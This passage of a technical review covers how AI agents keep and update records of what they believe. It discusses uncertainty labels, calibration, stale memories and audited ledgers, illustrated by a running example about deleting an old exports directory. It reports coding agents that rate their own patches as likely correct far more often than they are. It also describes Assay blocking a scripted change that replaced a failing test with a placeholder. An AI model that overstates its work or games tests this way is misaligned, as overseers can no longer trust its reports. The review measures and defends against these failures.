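In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an agent that marks each line of its record with a word for how certain that line is. The agent uses two copies of the same small model. The first, the belief-keeper, receives the goal, the previous record and the newest observation, and writes an updated record as a list of short statements. The second, the actor, receives the goal, the updated record and the newest observation, but not the rest of the history, and chooses an action.

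The list has to cover the agent's location, the known exits, the objects that matter to the goal, what the agent is carrying, and its progress. It may not contain plans. The prompt ties each label to a kind of evidence:

| Label | When the belief-keeper should use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | It observed this directly on this turn |
| Almost certain | It observed this earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since |
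| Probable | It inferred this from the goal or a strong pattern |
| Possible | It has not visited the place, but the context gives some reason to believe this |
| Unlikely | It visited nearby rooms and found no support |
| Doubtful | It has evidence against this |
| Unknown | It has no evidence |

These definitions are easier to apply than Kent's percentages, because the model only has to work out where a statement came from.

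In one game the agent stands in a pantry with a closed door to the south. Its record lists the south exit as possible and the location of a cookbook as unknown. After the agent opens the door, the exit becomes confirmed. Singh and colleagues present this as an example of correct labeling, but the same record mislabels a known fact. The game's text had described the pantry shelf as empty, and the record calls it "currently empty as observed", but the next line lists whether the shelf holds any items as unknown.

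### Training the belief-keeper and the actor together

Singh and colleagues first trained the belief-keeper on examples from GPT-5.4 mini to teach it the format. They then trained both models together by reinforcement learning. The actor earned 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. The belief-keeper earned a reward for every record it wrote:

$$R = r_{\text{format}} \times \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{tracking}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{success}}\right)$$

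- $r_{\text{format}}$ is zero for a record with an invalid structure, which cancels everything else.
- $r_{\text{tracking}}$ is the share of new facts that the record captures, multiplied by the share of its statements that are not out of date. If it captures four of five new facts and one of its ten statements is out of date, it earns $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.
- $r_{\text{correct}}$ gives full credit for a true statement with a suitable label, half for a true statement with a badly chosen label, and none for a false one. It averages over the statements that can be checked.
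- $r_{\text{diversity}}$ is highest when the record spreads its statements evenly over the seven labels.
- $r_{\text{success}}$ is positive if the agent goes on to win, with a discount that depends on the step.

Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged the tracking and correctness terms, and it had access to the true state of the game when judging correctness.

The diversity term can discourage accurate labels. An agent that has just observed everything in its record should mark every statement confirmed, but it would then score nothing for diversity. Singh and colleagues added the term to stop the belief-keeper from giving every statement the same label.

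### How the agent did in text games

The tests used three kinds of game from TextWorld, which generates text adventures. In Quest the agent finds and handles objects in the right order, in Treasure it searches a maze for one object, and in Cooking it finds a recipe and follows it. The models first trained only on Quest games of up to 15 turns, then played 200 harder games of each kind, with up to 100 turns. The table shows the average share of games won for base models with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

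| Agent | 3 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Model without training | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| Full history, trained on game results | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Progress record of Jiang and colleagues | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |

Singh and colleagues report a gain of 14.5 points for the smaller model over the strongest baseline trained by reinforcement learning. The gain was 13.3 points over the progress record, the best baseline overall, which uses a different kind of training.

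The larger model gained 5.3 points on average, with the gain coming from Quest and Treasure. In Cooking it won 69.0 percent of games, fewer than the full-history agent (75.5 percent) and about the same as the model without training (69.5 percent). Its prompt stayed about the same length throughout a game, whereas the full-history agent's prompt eventually exceeded the model's context window.

Agent-BRACE did modestly better than the alternatives on ALFWorld, a game of household chores. It succeeded in 30.7 percent of tasks, compared with 27.9 percent for the full-history agent and 24.3 percent for the model without training. These scores come from small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, solved most ALFWorld tasks without help in the experiments with external beliefs.

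### Which parts of the design mattered

Singh and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | 3 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Belief-keeper frozen, only the actor trained | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Prose summary instead of labeled statements | 39.4% | 45.3% |

With only two labels, "confirmed" and "unknown", the larger model scored 14 points lower and the smaller one 4.5 points lower. The belief-keeper had to mark an inference such as "the key is probably still in the living room" as either confirmed or unknown. A ledger with verified, assumed and unknown entries can record it as assumed. The experiment is therefore good evidence for having at least one category in the middle, but it doesn't show whether seven labels work better than three, because nobody tested three.

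The drop for prose summaries is also hard to interpret because, according to Singh and colleagues, the model that wrote them was frozen. This version therefore lost the labels, the list of separate statements and the training at once. A fairer comparison is with the frozen belief-keeper that still wrote labeled statements, which did about 11 or 12 points better than the summaries with both models.

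Training mattered more than the format. With a frozen belief-keeper, the larger model won 56.7 percent of games, fewer than it won with no training and no record. Without the initial examples from GPT-5.4 mini and the game-specific parts of the prompt, the full system won 69.3 percent, below the full-history agent's 74.0 percent. Designers who can't say in advance what a record should cover may see a smaller benefit, or none.

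The judge's contribution is less clear. Without the two terms the judge scored, the larger model's average fell only to 75.3 percent, and its success in Cooking rose from 69.0 to 82.0 percent, higher than any baseline.

### Testing whether the labels match the truth

Labels are calibrated if statements with the same label turn out true as often as the label implies. If "probable" means 75 percent, three in four probable statements should be true. The Brier score, which Singh and colleagues used to test this, is the average squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

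$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose an agent gives "no job on this server reads the files" a probability of 0.9, "no job on any other server reads them" 0.8, and "a backup exists" 0.5. The first and third statements are true, and the second is false. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.30. Lower scores are better. An agent that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25 whatever the truth was, so one confident mistake gave this agent a worse score than an agent that knew nothing.

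To score Agent-BRACE, Singh and colleagues converted its labels to probabilities: about 1 for "confirmed", 0.75 for "probable", 0.5 for "possible", 0.25 for "doubtful" and 0 for "unknown". The larger model's score on Quest, where lower is better, fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14. They incorrectly write that it stays well below the chance level of 0.25 throughout. It was above 0.25 at every step, so a belief-keeper that labeled every statement "possible" would have scored better.

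Part of this poor result comes from assigning "unknown" a probability of 0, which treats having no evidence as being sure that a statement is false. Of the statements labeled unknown, 68 percent were true in the first few steps of a game and 54 percent in the later ones. Each true one receives the maximum penalty of 1, so these statements scored 0.68 and 0.54 on average, whereas a probability of 0.5 would have given 0.25. Many of them were also closer to questions than to claims, such as "The location of the cookbook is unknown", which has no truth value that a judge could compare with a probability. Kent avoided the problem by keeping his word for "no estimate" off the scale, while Agent-BRACE places "unknown" at the bottom, below "doubtful".

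The growing share of confirmed statements can also explain the improvement during a game. That share rose from 21 to 52 percent as the agent explored. Statements about what the agent has just seen are easy to get right, so the score could fall even if none of the labels became more accurate.

The labels at the top of the scale did better, with at least 91 percent of "almost certain" statements and 95 percent of "confirmed" ones judged true. The judge was Qwen3-30B, which had also supplied rewards during training, so the belief-keeper may have learned to write statements that this model accepts. Even if the figures are accurate, a plan that depends on ten confirmed statements that fail independently has only about a 60 percent chance that all ten are true.

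### Keeping rival conclusions with BeliefMem

A label marks how certain one statement is, but an agent often has to choose between several explanations of the same events. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose calls to an outside service, API X, keep timing out. An ordinary memory stores "API X failed", so the agent stops using the service and never makes the call that could prove the note wrong. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions about API X, each with a number for how certain it is.

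A language model reads each new observation, extracts candidate conclusions and says how strongly the observation supports each one. A new candidate enters the memory with that strength as its number $p$, but never below 0.7 or above 0.9. When a later observation supports the same candidate with strength $\Delta$, code updates the number by a rule called noisy-OR:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\bigl(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99\bigr)$$

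The rule treats each observation as an independent chance of establishing the conclusion, so the remaining doubt $1 - p$ shrinks by a factor of $1 - \Delta$ each time. When an observation supports a rival candidate instead, the old one drops to 0.25, and the memory archives its previous value. If each timeout has a strength of 0.6 and a later success has 0.8, the numbers develop like this:

| Observation | "API X is broken" | "API X limits how often it can be called" |
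|---|---|---|
| First timeout | 0.70 | |
| Second timeout | 0.88 | |
| Third timeout | 0.95 | |
| A call succeeds after a pause | 0.25 | 0.80 |

These numbers differ from Bayesian beliefs. They need not add up to one, and the update rule never compares how well rival conclusions predict an observation. Three timeouts therefore raise "broken" to 0.95, although a limit on calls would explain them equally well. The rule also counts repeated evidence as new, so if an agent extracts "the exports are unused" from the same directory name three times, the number rises as if three sources had agreed. A single contrary observation reduces a candidate to 0.25 whether one observation or twenty had supported it. Liao and colleagues call the numbers confidence scores for ranking and updating, and state that they are not calibrated probabilities.

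BeliefMem was tested on ALFWorld with a Qwen3 model of 80 billion parameters. Its memory came from expert demonstrations of other tasks, so it held general lessons rather than beliefs about the house the agent was in. With half of the demonstrations, the agent succeeded in 59.9 percent of tasks, compared with 54.0 percent for the best rival memory system and 22.4 percent with no memory. With all of the demonstrations, it succeeded in 58.7 percent. The lead is fragile, since BeliefMem did worse than that rival at three of the six memory sizes tested. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, BeliefMem had the best average score with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

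Two of their ablations help to separate the value of alternatives from the value of numbers:

| What the agent sees | ALFWorld success | LoCoMo score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most likely conclusion | 28.7% | 22.6 |
| All the candidates, without numbers | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| All the candidates, with numbers | 59.9% | 42.4 |

On ALFWorld, most of the gain came from showing the agent the alternatives, and the numbers added 8 points. On LoCoMo, where the agent must often decide between conflicting statements, the numbers added more than the alternatives did. But the table probably overstates what the alternatives contribute, because the version that stores one conclusion is a weak baseline. On ALFWorld, it did worse than several ordinary memory systems that also store single conclusions.

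### How well agents judge their own chances

Both systems depend on a language model's own confidence estimates, which can be good on short questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions, two frontier models achieved better Brier scores than the human tester. Agents do much worse when judging long tasks.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 software tasks. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.

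| Model | Average estimate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An overconfident agent could still be useful if it gave higher estimates to its successes than to its failures. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The reviewers scored between 0.51 and 0.58. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs instead of checking that the patch was correct, the estimates came closer to the truth. But GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so it was no better at telling them apart.

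How well an agent's confidence predicts success also depends on when it is reported. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models that researched hard questions on the web and gave a confidence score at every step. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77 percent, but 31 percent of the attempts succeeded. The AUROC was at most 0.60 at that point and rose to 0.85 at the final step. Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents switching lines of search, since confidence in an abandoned line has little to do with the final answer. In command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less often, the midway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78.

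A very simple predictor can match an agent's own estimate of its chance of success. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions and estimated its chance of success at each step. Its estimates had a Brier score of 0.251 (lower is better), about the same as always answering 50 percent. A formula that used only the number of steps taken so far scored 0.228.

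Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence in each step does not give accurate confidence in the whole task. If an agent is right 90 percent of the time about each of two premises, both premises hold 90 percent of the time when its errors always occur together, but only 80 percent when they never do. The agent therefore can't tell from the labels on a ledger's entries how likely it is that everything a plan relies on is true.

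Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model according to the Brier score of its predictions about its own success. An agent does best under this rule by giving its honest estimate. If its real chance of success is 70 percent, it can expect a penalty of 0.21 for answering 0.7, 0.25 for answering 0.5, and 0.30 for claiming certainty. On ALFWorld, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned which tasks were hard for it, and was much less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

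All of these agents rated their chances of completing a whole task, while a label in a ledger marks how certain one statement about the world is. An agent might accurately rate its certainty that "a job reads these files" and still misjudge whether its patch works. But a model that overrates its finished work may also be too sure of its assumptions.

### Grading the assumptions in a ledger

A ledger can keep its three statuses and add degrees only to the assumptions. Verified entries already point to an observation, and an unknown entry is a question, which needs an answer before it can have a probability. For the entry "nothing still reads the files", the grades might change as follows:

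| Evidence in the ledger | Status | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The directory's name | Assumed | Possible |
| A search of this server's scheduler found no job | Assumed | Probable |
| Searches of every server found no job, and a year of access logs shows no reads | Assumed | Almost certain |

If the scaffold blocks every deletion that relies on an assumption, the grades have no effect on which deletions it blocks. They help when the agent has time to check only some of its assumptions, or when a reviewer wants to know which entry is weakest. Seven grades may be more than these uses require. Kent found 11 too many for human analysts, and Agent-BRACE tested no number between two and seven.

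The evidence that graded labels improve an agent's actions comes from models with 3 and 4 billion parameters that were trained in text games where a judge could look up the truth. BeliefMem needed no training and ran on larger models, but its numbers are not meant as probabilities. A developer who adds certainty words to a commercial model's prompt usually can't train the model to use them properly, and it may well choose words that are too strong.

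Basing grades on the kind of evidence, as Agent-BRACE's prompt does, offers some protection against overconfidence because ordinary code can check part of each grade. The scaffold can reject the grade "probable" for any assumption that cites no tool output. The assumption "nothing still reads the files" would then stay at "possible" until the agent had run the scheduler search, however sure the model was.

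## Keeping the ledger correct as the world changes

Suppose the user asks the agent to wait until morning before deleting `exports_old`. Overnight, a colleague copies three new files into the directory. The ledger still lists the count of 1,140 files as a verified fact, because nothing connects the entry to the directory it describes.

An entry can expire like this, but it can also be wrong from the start, contradict another entry, or survive an observation that should have changed it. Each error needs a different check:

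| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Expired fact | "1,140 files", from yesterday's listing | The entry's age, or a new listing |
| Contradictory entries | "1,140 files" and "1,143 files" | Comparing entries about the same directory |
| Ignored observation | A new listing shows last night's files, but the plan still calls the directory unused | Comparing the listing with what the agent expected |
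| Inference recorded as fact | "Nothing reads the files", marked verified | Comparing the entry with its source |

### How quickly a fact expires

Suppose the agent is 95 percent certain of a condition when it checks, for example that no job on any server reads the directory. Each hour there is a 2 percent chance that the condition ends, and once it has ended it does not return. After $t$ hours, the probability that it still holds is

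$$p(t) = 0.95 \times 0.98^{t}$$

After 24 hours this is 0.585, and after 32 hours the entry is more likely false than true. The calculation is the prediction step of the Bayes filter, repeated every hour without a new observation. A ledger of sentences has no such step, so an entry keeps the label "verified" or "almost certain" however old it gets. The table shows how much depends on the rate of change:

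| Hours since the check | 0.1% chance of ending per hour | 2% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 94% | 84% | 50% |
| 24 | 93% | 58.5% | 8% |
| 48 | 91% | 36% | 1% |

The quality of the first check matters much less. If a more thorough search had made the agent 99 percent certain, the middle figure a day later would be 61 percent instead of 58.5 percent.

Someone has to estimate the rate. If the scheduler's log shows 15 new jobs in the past 30 days, then someone adds a job in about 2 percent of hours. Few of those jobs would read this directory, so the entry expires more slowly than that. Even a rough estimate separates facts that last for months, such as the server's operating system, from facts that last for minutes, such as who is logged in. How soon the agent should recheck an entry also depends on the action it is planning, which a later section discusses.

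### Claims that lapse when the code changes

If a scaffold can detect a change directly, it does not need to estimate from an entry's age whether the entry is still true. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a way to detect changes that affect coding agents' claims, such as "the tests for this module pass". Its program stores each claim with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of files. Any edit to those files produces a different hash. The claim counts as valid only while the stored hash matches the current one.

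The difficulty is choosing which files to hash. If a module called `app` imports one called `core`, an edit to `core` can break the tests for `app` without changing a line of `app`. A hash of `app` alone would miss this. A hash of the whole repository would catch it, but then every edit would cancel every claim. Assay's hash covers the module and every module it imports, directly or indirectly. Tiwari and colleagues prove that a claim lapses exactly when something in this set changes, apart from the remote chance that two different files have the same hash.

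They tested the rule on public repositories by changing four modules at random, 100 times over, and counting how many claims lapsed:

| Repository | Hash of the whole repository | Module and everything it depends on | Module alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastAPI (195 modules) | 100% | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| Axum (90 modules) | 100% | 66.3% | 4.4% |
| Gin (7 modules) | 100% | 81.9% | 57.1% |

The middle column is the share of claims that actually needed a new check. Tiwari and colleagues report that hashing the module alone missed between 23 and 68 percent of the necessary lapses across five repositories, averaged over the random edits. If we pool all the edits, the figures implied by the table are higher, about 73 percent for FastAPI and 93 percent for Axum, because edits to a widely used module invalidate most of the claims at once.

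Assay also accepts or blocks changes to the main code. In 12 scripted scenarios, it accepted all three honest changes and blocked all nine dishonest or inadequate ones. In one of the blocked changes, the script had replaced a failing test with a placeholder, and Assay detected that fewer tests had run than before. No language model took part, so the results do not show whether agents work better with Assay. The proof also assumes a complete list of imports, but for most programming languages Assay finds imports by matching text patterns, which can miss modules that a program loads while running.

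The same method would work for part of the export directory's ledger. The scaffold could store a hash of the directory listing beside the file count and compare it with a new hash just before the deletion. The hash could not show whether the entry "nothing still reads the files" had become false, because no file on the server changes when an auditor decides to open the exports.

### Two entries about the same fact

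When a second listing shows 1,143 files, the agent can overwrite the old entry, mark it as out of date, or add the new one beside it. The choice matters most when the ledger is too long for the prompt and the scaffold retrieves only the entries that look relevant.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval on 468 Wikidata facts that had changed over time, such as the team of the cyclist Peter Sagan. A memory might contain both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and the later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Both match the question "which team does he play for now?" about equally well. A common method that ranks statements by similarity to the question put an outdated one first 53 percent of the time.

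Reordering the two closest matches by date put the current statement first in 92.5 percent of cases, up from 46.4 percent. This did not reliably improve answers from models that read the top five statements. GLM-4.6 went from 61.1 to 67.7 percent correct, but Qwen2.5-14B fell from 55.8 to 32.9 percent. The old statement was still in the prompt, and neither statement had a visible date.

To isolate the cause, Murshed compared two memories whose top results matched on every question. One had overwritten the older versions of each statement, while the other still returned them lower in its results.

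| What the model read | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Current statement, older versions overwritten | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Current statement first, older versions below | 32.7% | 68.4% |
| The same with a year beside each statement | 98.3% | 95.7% |

Showing the year helped nearly as much as deleting the old versions, provided the years are right. A ledger that records when each fact was observed can therefore keep old versions with little loss of accuracy, as long as the scaffold includes those times in the prompt.

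Overwriting can also delete unrelated facts. Murshed reimplemented ERASE, a published method in which a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete the stored facts closest to each new one. When Qwen2.5-14B made these decisions, it deleted facts about people the new statement did not mention. For 13 percent of the facts, the memory returned no version.

Marking old entries as invalid avoids such losses, but only if the search uses the marks. Graphiti, a memory system already in use, marked 157 of 179 outdated statements as invalid, but its default search did not use these marks. It ranked the current fact first for 34.7 percent of questions, and for 83.3 percent after Murshed changed the search to use them.

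The program also has to recognize when two entries are about the same thing. When later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, a method that looked for full names put the current fact first in 16.9 percent of cases, down from 97.2 percent. A ledger can avoid many of these failures by giving each subject a fixed identifier, such as a directory's full path.

The newest entry isn't always right. If a company's documentation places the backup on server 1 and an administrator later mentions server 2, either may be mistaken. *StateFuse* (2026) compared keeping both statements with keeping only the latest. Each approach correctly answered 97.5 percent of 282 questions involving conflicts, but keeping both statements also revealed the conflicts. *StateFuse* reports that this was safer when the agent could decline to answer until it had checked.

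### Changes that no one announces

Suppose an administrator mentions that the company has moved its scheduled jobs to another machine. The entry "a search of this server's scheduler found no job" is still true, but it no longer supports the assumption that nothing reads the files in `exports_old`. The administrator didn't mention that directory, so a program that checks for conflicts by comparing statements about the same directory would miss the problem.

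Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict and distinguish two kinds. In the simpler kind, old and new evidence concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the harder kind, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

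The benchmark has 400 such scenarios within conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario leads to three requests. The first asks directly whether the old belief still holds. The second takes the old belief for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third is an ordinary request, such as planning this week's commute, that the assistant can only handle well if it has registered the change. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same attribute and the second is for changes to a linked one.

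| System | Direct question | Request that assumes the old belief | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the models without a special memory. When asked, it usually identified a belief as out of date, but it usually answered as if the same belief were true when the request assumed it.

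These requests may be harder to judge than the scoring allows. Someone who mentions riding every day some time after breaking a leg might have recovered, so the request is itself new evidence, and a good assistant would probably ask whether the leg has healed.

Chao and colleagues examined how LightMem, the strongest of the five existing memory systems they tested, handles outdated entries. When new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved three entries, and these included the related old entry 60.5 percent of the time. It marked only 3.3 percent of those old entries for an update, so the old and new versions usually stayed in memory together.

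Their own system, CUPMEM, reviews old entries as soon as new evidence arrives. It looks up entries about the attribute that changed and entries that may depend on it, much as a program can follow a ledger's dependency links in reverse. A model then decides whether to keep each entry, replace it, mark it stale or mark it unknown. The "unknown" mark stops the agent from using the old value even when no new value is known. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, but on ordinary requests GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

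*TRACE* (2026) tracks which memories are still valid. With a Gemini model, it scored about 91 percent on the early part of the harder half of the benchmark and about 90 percent on the middle part, compared with 78 and 70 percent for a static baseline. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a check on the draft answer that raised the share of answers matching the user's current preference from 30.8 to 45.8 percent on another benchmark, HorizonBench.

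### Observations that change nothing

Sometimes the new evidence is in the prompt and the agent fails to use it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ALFWorld agent that needs a knife. It goes to a table with a knife on it, writes that it still needs to find one, and leaves to search a drawer.

Agents that worked from a prompt alone made an error of this kind in 20 percent of failed attempts and 10 percent of successful ones. Wang and colleagues found such errors in 77 percent of failures and 7 percent of successes among agents fine-tuned on example solutions, and the figures after reinforcement learning were similar.

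To find out why the trained agents overlooked facts, Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which this happened. They interrupted each agent with a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact and compared how strongly the model favored each answer. Before the relevant action, the model favored neither. After the action, but before the result appeared, it strongly favored the wrong answer. The result weakened this preference a little, but the model still favored the wrong answer. They call this *belief inertia*, meaning that the agent expects a certain outcome and keeps believing in it after seeing a different one.

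Adding a correct description of the environment to the prompt corrected the models' beliefs and markedly raised their success rates. This is fairly good evidence that the false beliefs caused failures. The description may also have included facts that the agent had not yet seen, which would help separately from correcting false beliefs.

Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write three things before each action:

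1. **Estimate:** what it expected its last action to reveal, such as a knife on the coffee table.
2. **Verify:** whether the observation confirms or contradicts this.
3. **Update:** a new description of the world, which replaces the transcript in later prompts.

Wang and colleagues tested it in three simulated household and science environments. The table gives success rates on tasks unlike those in training. The prompted agent used ReAct, and the trained agent learned through a common form of reinforcement learning.

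| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 47.6% | 12.8% | 57.8% |
| The same with Estimate-Verify-Update | 49.8% | 13.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 70.8% | 24.8% | 52.8% |
| The same with Estimate-Verify-Update | 79.1% | 36.0% | 70.8% |

Across all tests, the average gain from Estimate-Verify-Update was 3.3 points for prompted agents and about 10 points for trained ones. Extra reasoning alone does not explain the gain, because prompting DeepSeek V3.2 to reflect several times on ALFWorld used more reasoning tokens than Estimate-Verify-Update and reached only 46.3 percent. For Qwen2.5-3B, total tokens per task fell from 1,213 to 893 because the written belief was shorter than the history.

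According to the method's equations, however, the prompt already contains the new observation when the model writes its "estimate", so the model can adjust the estimate to fit rather than make a real prediction. A scaffold could prevent this by asking for the estimate before it runs the command. For the export directory, the agent would write "1,140 files" before the second listing, and ordinary code could then report the difference of three.

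### Reviewing each update before the agent relies on it

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaffold called Progression of States that reviews every change to the agent's record. The record contains a description of the world, the goal, a list of what the agent still has to learn, and a list of what it still has to achieve.

The description of the world consists of *entities*, such as a directory or a server, *states* in ordinary language, such as "last modified eleven months ago", and *relations* between entities, such as "is stored on". Each state and relation has a confidence score, its source and, if available, supporting evidence. Questions such as "does a backup exist?" and goals such as "free 200 gigabytes" would go on separate lists. The agent works on one item at a time until it is resolved.

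After each action, the agent drafts a new version of the record. An auditor, which is a separate call to the same model, checks the draft for entries that conflict with each other, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for entries that the observations contradict or do not support. It sends its findings to the agent, which revises the draft before committing it. A broader audit runs every 8 steps, or every 32 in one benchmark. The agent can overrule the auditor, so the audit is a weaker safeguard than a rule that only code may mark an entry as verified.

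A second mechanism detects when the agent has stopped making progress. It looks at the last eight updates and calculates a health score:

$$H = 1 - \max_{X}\,\bigl[P_X \times \max(S, R)\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is one of the two lists, and $P_X$ is the share of items open at the start of this window that stayed open throughout. $S$ is the share of updates that made no progress. $R$ measures how often the part of the record about the current item returned to an earlier version. If $H$ falls to 0.25 or below, the scaffold treats the agent as trapped.

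For example, suppose all the items are still open and seven of the eight updates made no progress. Then $H = 1 - 1 \times 0.875 = 0.125$, and the scaffold intervenes. If half the items had closed, $H$ would be about 0.56 and the agent would continue. Multiplying by $P_X$ prevents false alarms during a long search, because an agent that makes progress at every step without repeating itself scores 1 even if none of its questions are settled.

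The scaffold then adds an instruction based on how the agent is stuck. If the record barely changes, the instruction is to avoid the action that isn't working. If the agent is going in circles, the instruction is to stop repeating the same step. If the record keeps changing in ways unrelated to the current item, the instruction is to return to that item. In one test, an agent had to find out why a company's inventory service was slow. It kept searching logs that could not distinguish a slow database from a problem inside the service. After the scaffold added an instruction to find evidence that would separate the two, the agent took three more unhelpful steps, then examined processor use and submitted the correct diagnosis.

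### What Progression of States gained and what it cost

Luo and colleagues compared the scaffold with several alternatives on four benchmarks. Besides ALFWorld, they used LOCA-Bench, where agents carry out office and data tasks with tools, RCA-100, where they find the cause of faults in online services, and ClinDiag, where they diagnose patients by asking for findings. Each cell shows the success rate with the raw transcript, then with Progression of States:

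| Benchmark | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7% → 88.8% | 81.3% → 94.0% | 93.3% → 97.0% |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6% → 56.4% | 69.7% → 74.3% | 62.9% → 70.9% |
| RCA-100 | 24.3% → 38.8% | 36.9% → 51.5% | 32.0% → 49.5% |
| ClinDiag | 38.9% → 45.0% | 49.2% → 54.8% | 46.9% → 52.2% |

It scored higher than every alternative in all 12 comparisons, though some of the leads are small. GLM-5.3's gain on ALFWorld is five more successes in 134 tasks.

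Without the consistency check, the structured record brought almost no benefit on LOCA-Bench, which is evidence against unaudited ledgers. The three models scored 44.6, 67.4 and 62.7 percent, which was one point above the raw transcript for Qwen3.7-Plus and slightly below it for the other two. On ClinDiag, removing the check lowered scores by less than one point. Removing the detection of stalled progress lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, depending on the benchmark and model.

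On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, the scaffold used about 1.8 million tokens per case, 5.06 times the 356,000 used with the raw transcript. The acting agent used 21 percent fewer tokens, but writing the record took 697,000 and the auditor used 822,000. With the scaffold, the agent diagnosed 40 of the 103 cases correctly instead of 25, or roughly 10 million extra tokens for each additional correct diagnosis. Luo and colleagues did not test how well the agent would do with the same token budget if it attempted each case five times and took the most common answer.

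The auditor also checks the record against past observations, not the current environment. If a colleague copies files into `exports_old` overnight, the recorded file count will be wrong but will still match everything the agent has seen, so the audit would pass it.

### Recording only what an auditor has confirmed

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, use an auditor that inspects the environment itself. Their scaffold divides a task into rounds and splits the work of each round among three roles:

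- A *manager* keeps the record of requirements, files produced and facts found. It has no access to the computer, and it sets one subtask at a time.
- An *executor* starts with a fresh context, carries out the subtask and writes a report. The scaffold then discards its transcript.
- An *auditor* examines the result with tools for reading only. It sees the executor's report but not its reasoning. If the scaffold detects that the auditor changed a relevant file, that audit cannot support an entry.

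The manager marks each record as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It can mark a record completed only when a clean audit supports that status, so an executor's report that it has finished is not enough.

LongHorizon-Harness raised Qwen3.7-Plus's success rate from 51.8 to 80.7 percent on WeaveBench, whose tasks combine desktop programs with a command line, and from 69.7 to 77.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. In one WeaveBench task, the agent without the harness noticed that a dialog box did not respond but kept going back to it for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the record listed the failed attempt and the missing evidence, and later executors collected that evidence.

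The method works less well when progress consists of uncertain inferences. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, LongHorizon-Harness beat the raw transcript on ALFWorld with every model. With GLM-5.3, however, it scored below the raw transcript on both RCA-100 (31.1 percent against 32.0) and ClinDiag (45.5 against 46.9). An auditor can open a document and count its headings, but it has no similar way to confirm that a patient probably has a particular disease. The test also put LongHorizon-Harness at some disadvantage, because its auditor's queries to the environment counted against the agent's limited number of actions.

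A scaffold could check entries such as a file count by inspecting the environment. For entries such as "nothing reads the files", which no single observation settles, it could use the confidence scores and audits from Progression of States.

### Whether stronger models need the ledger less

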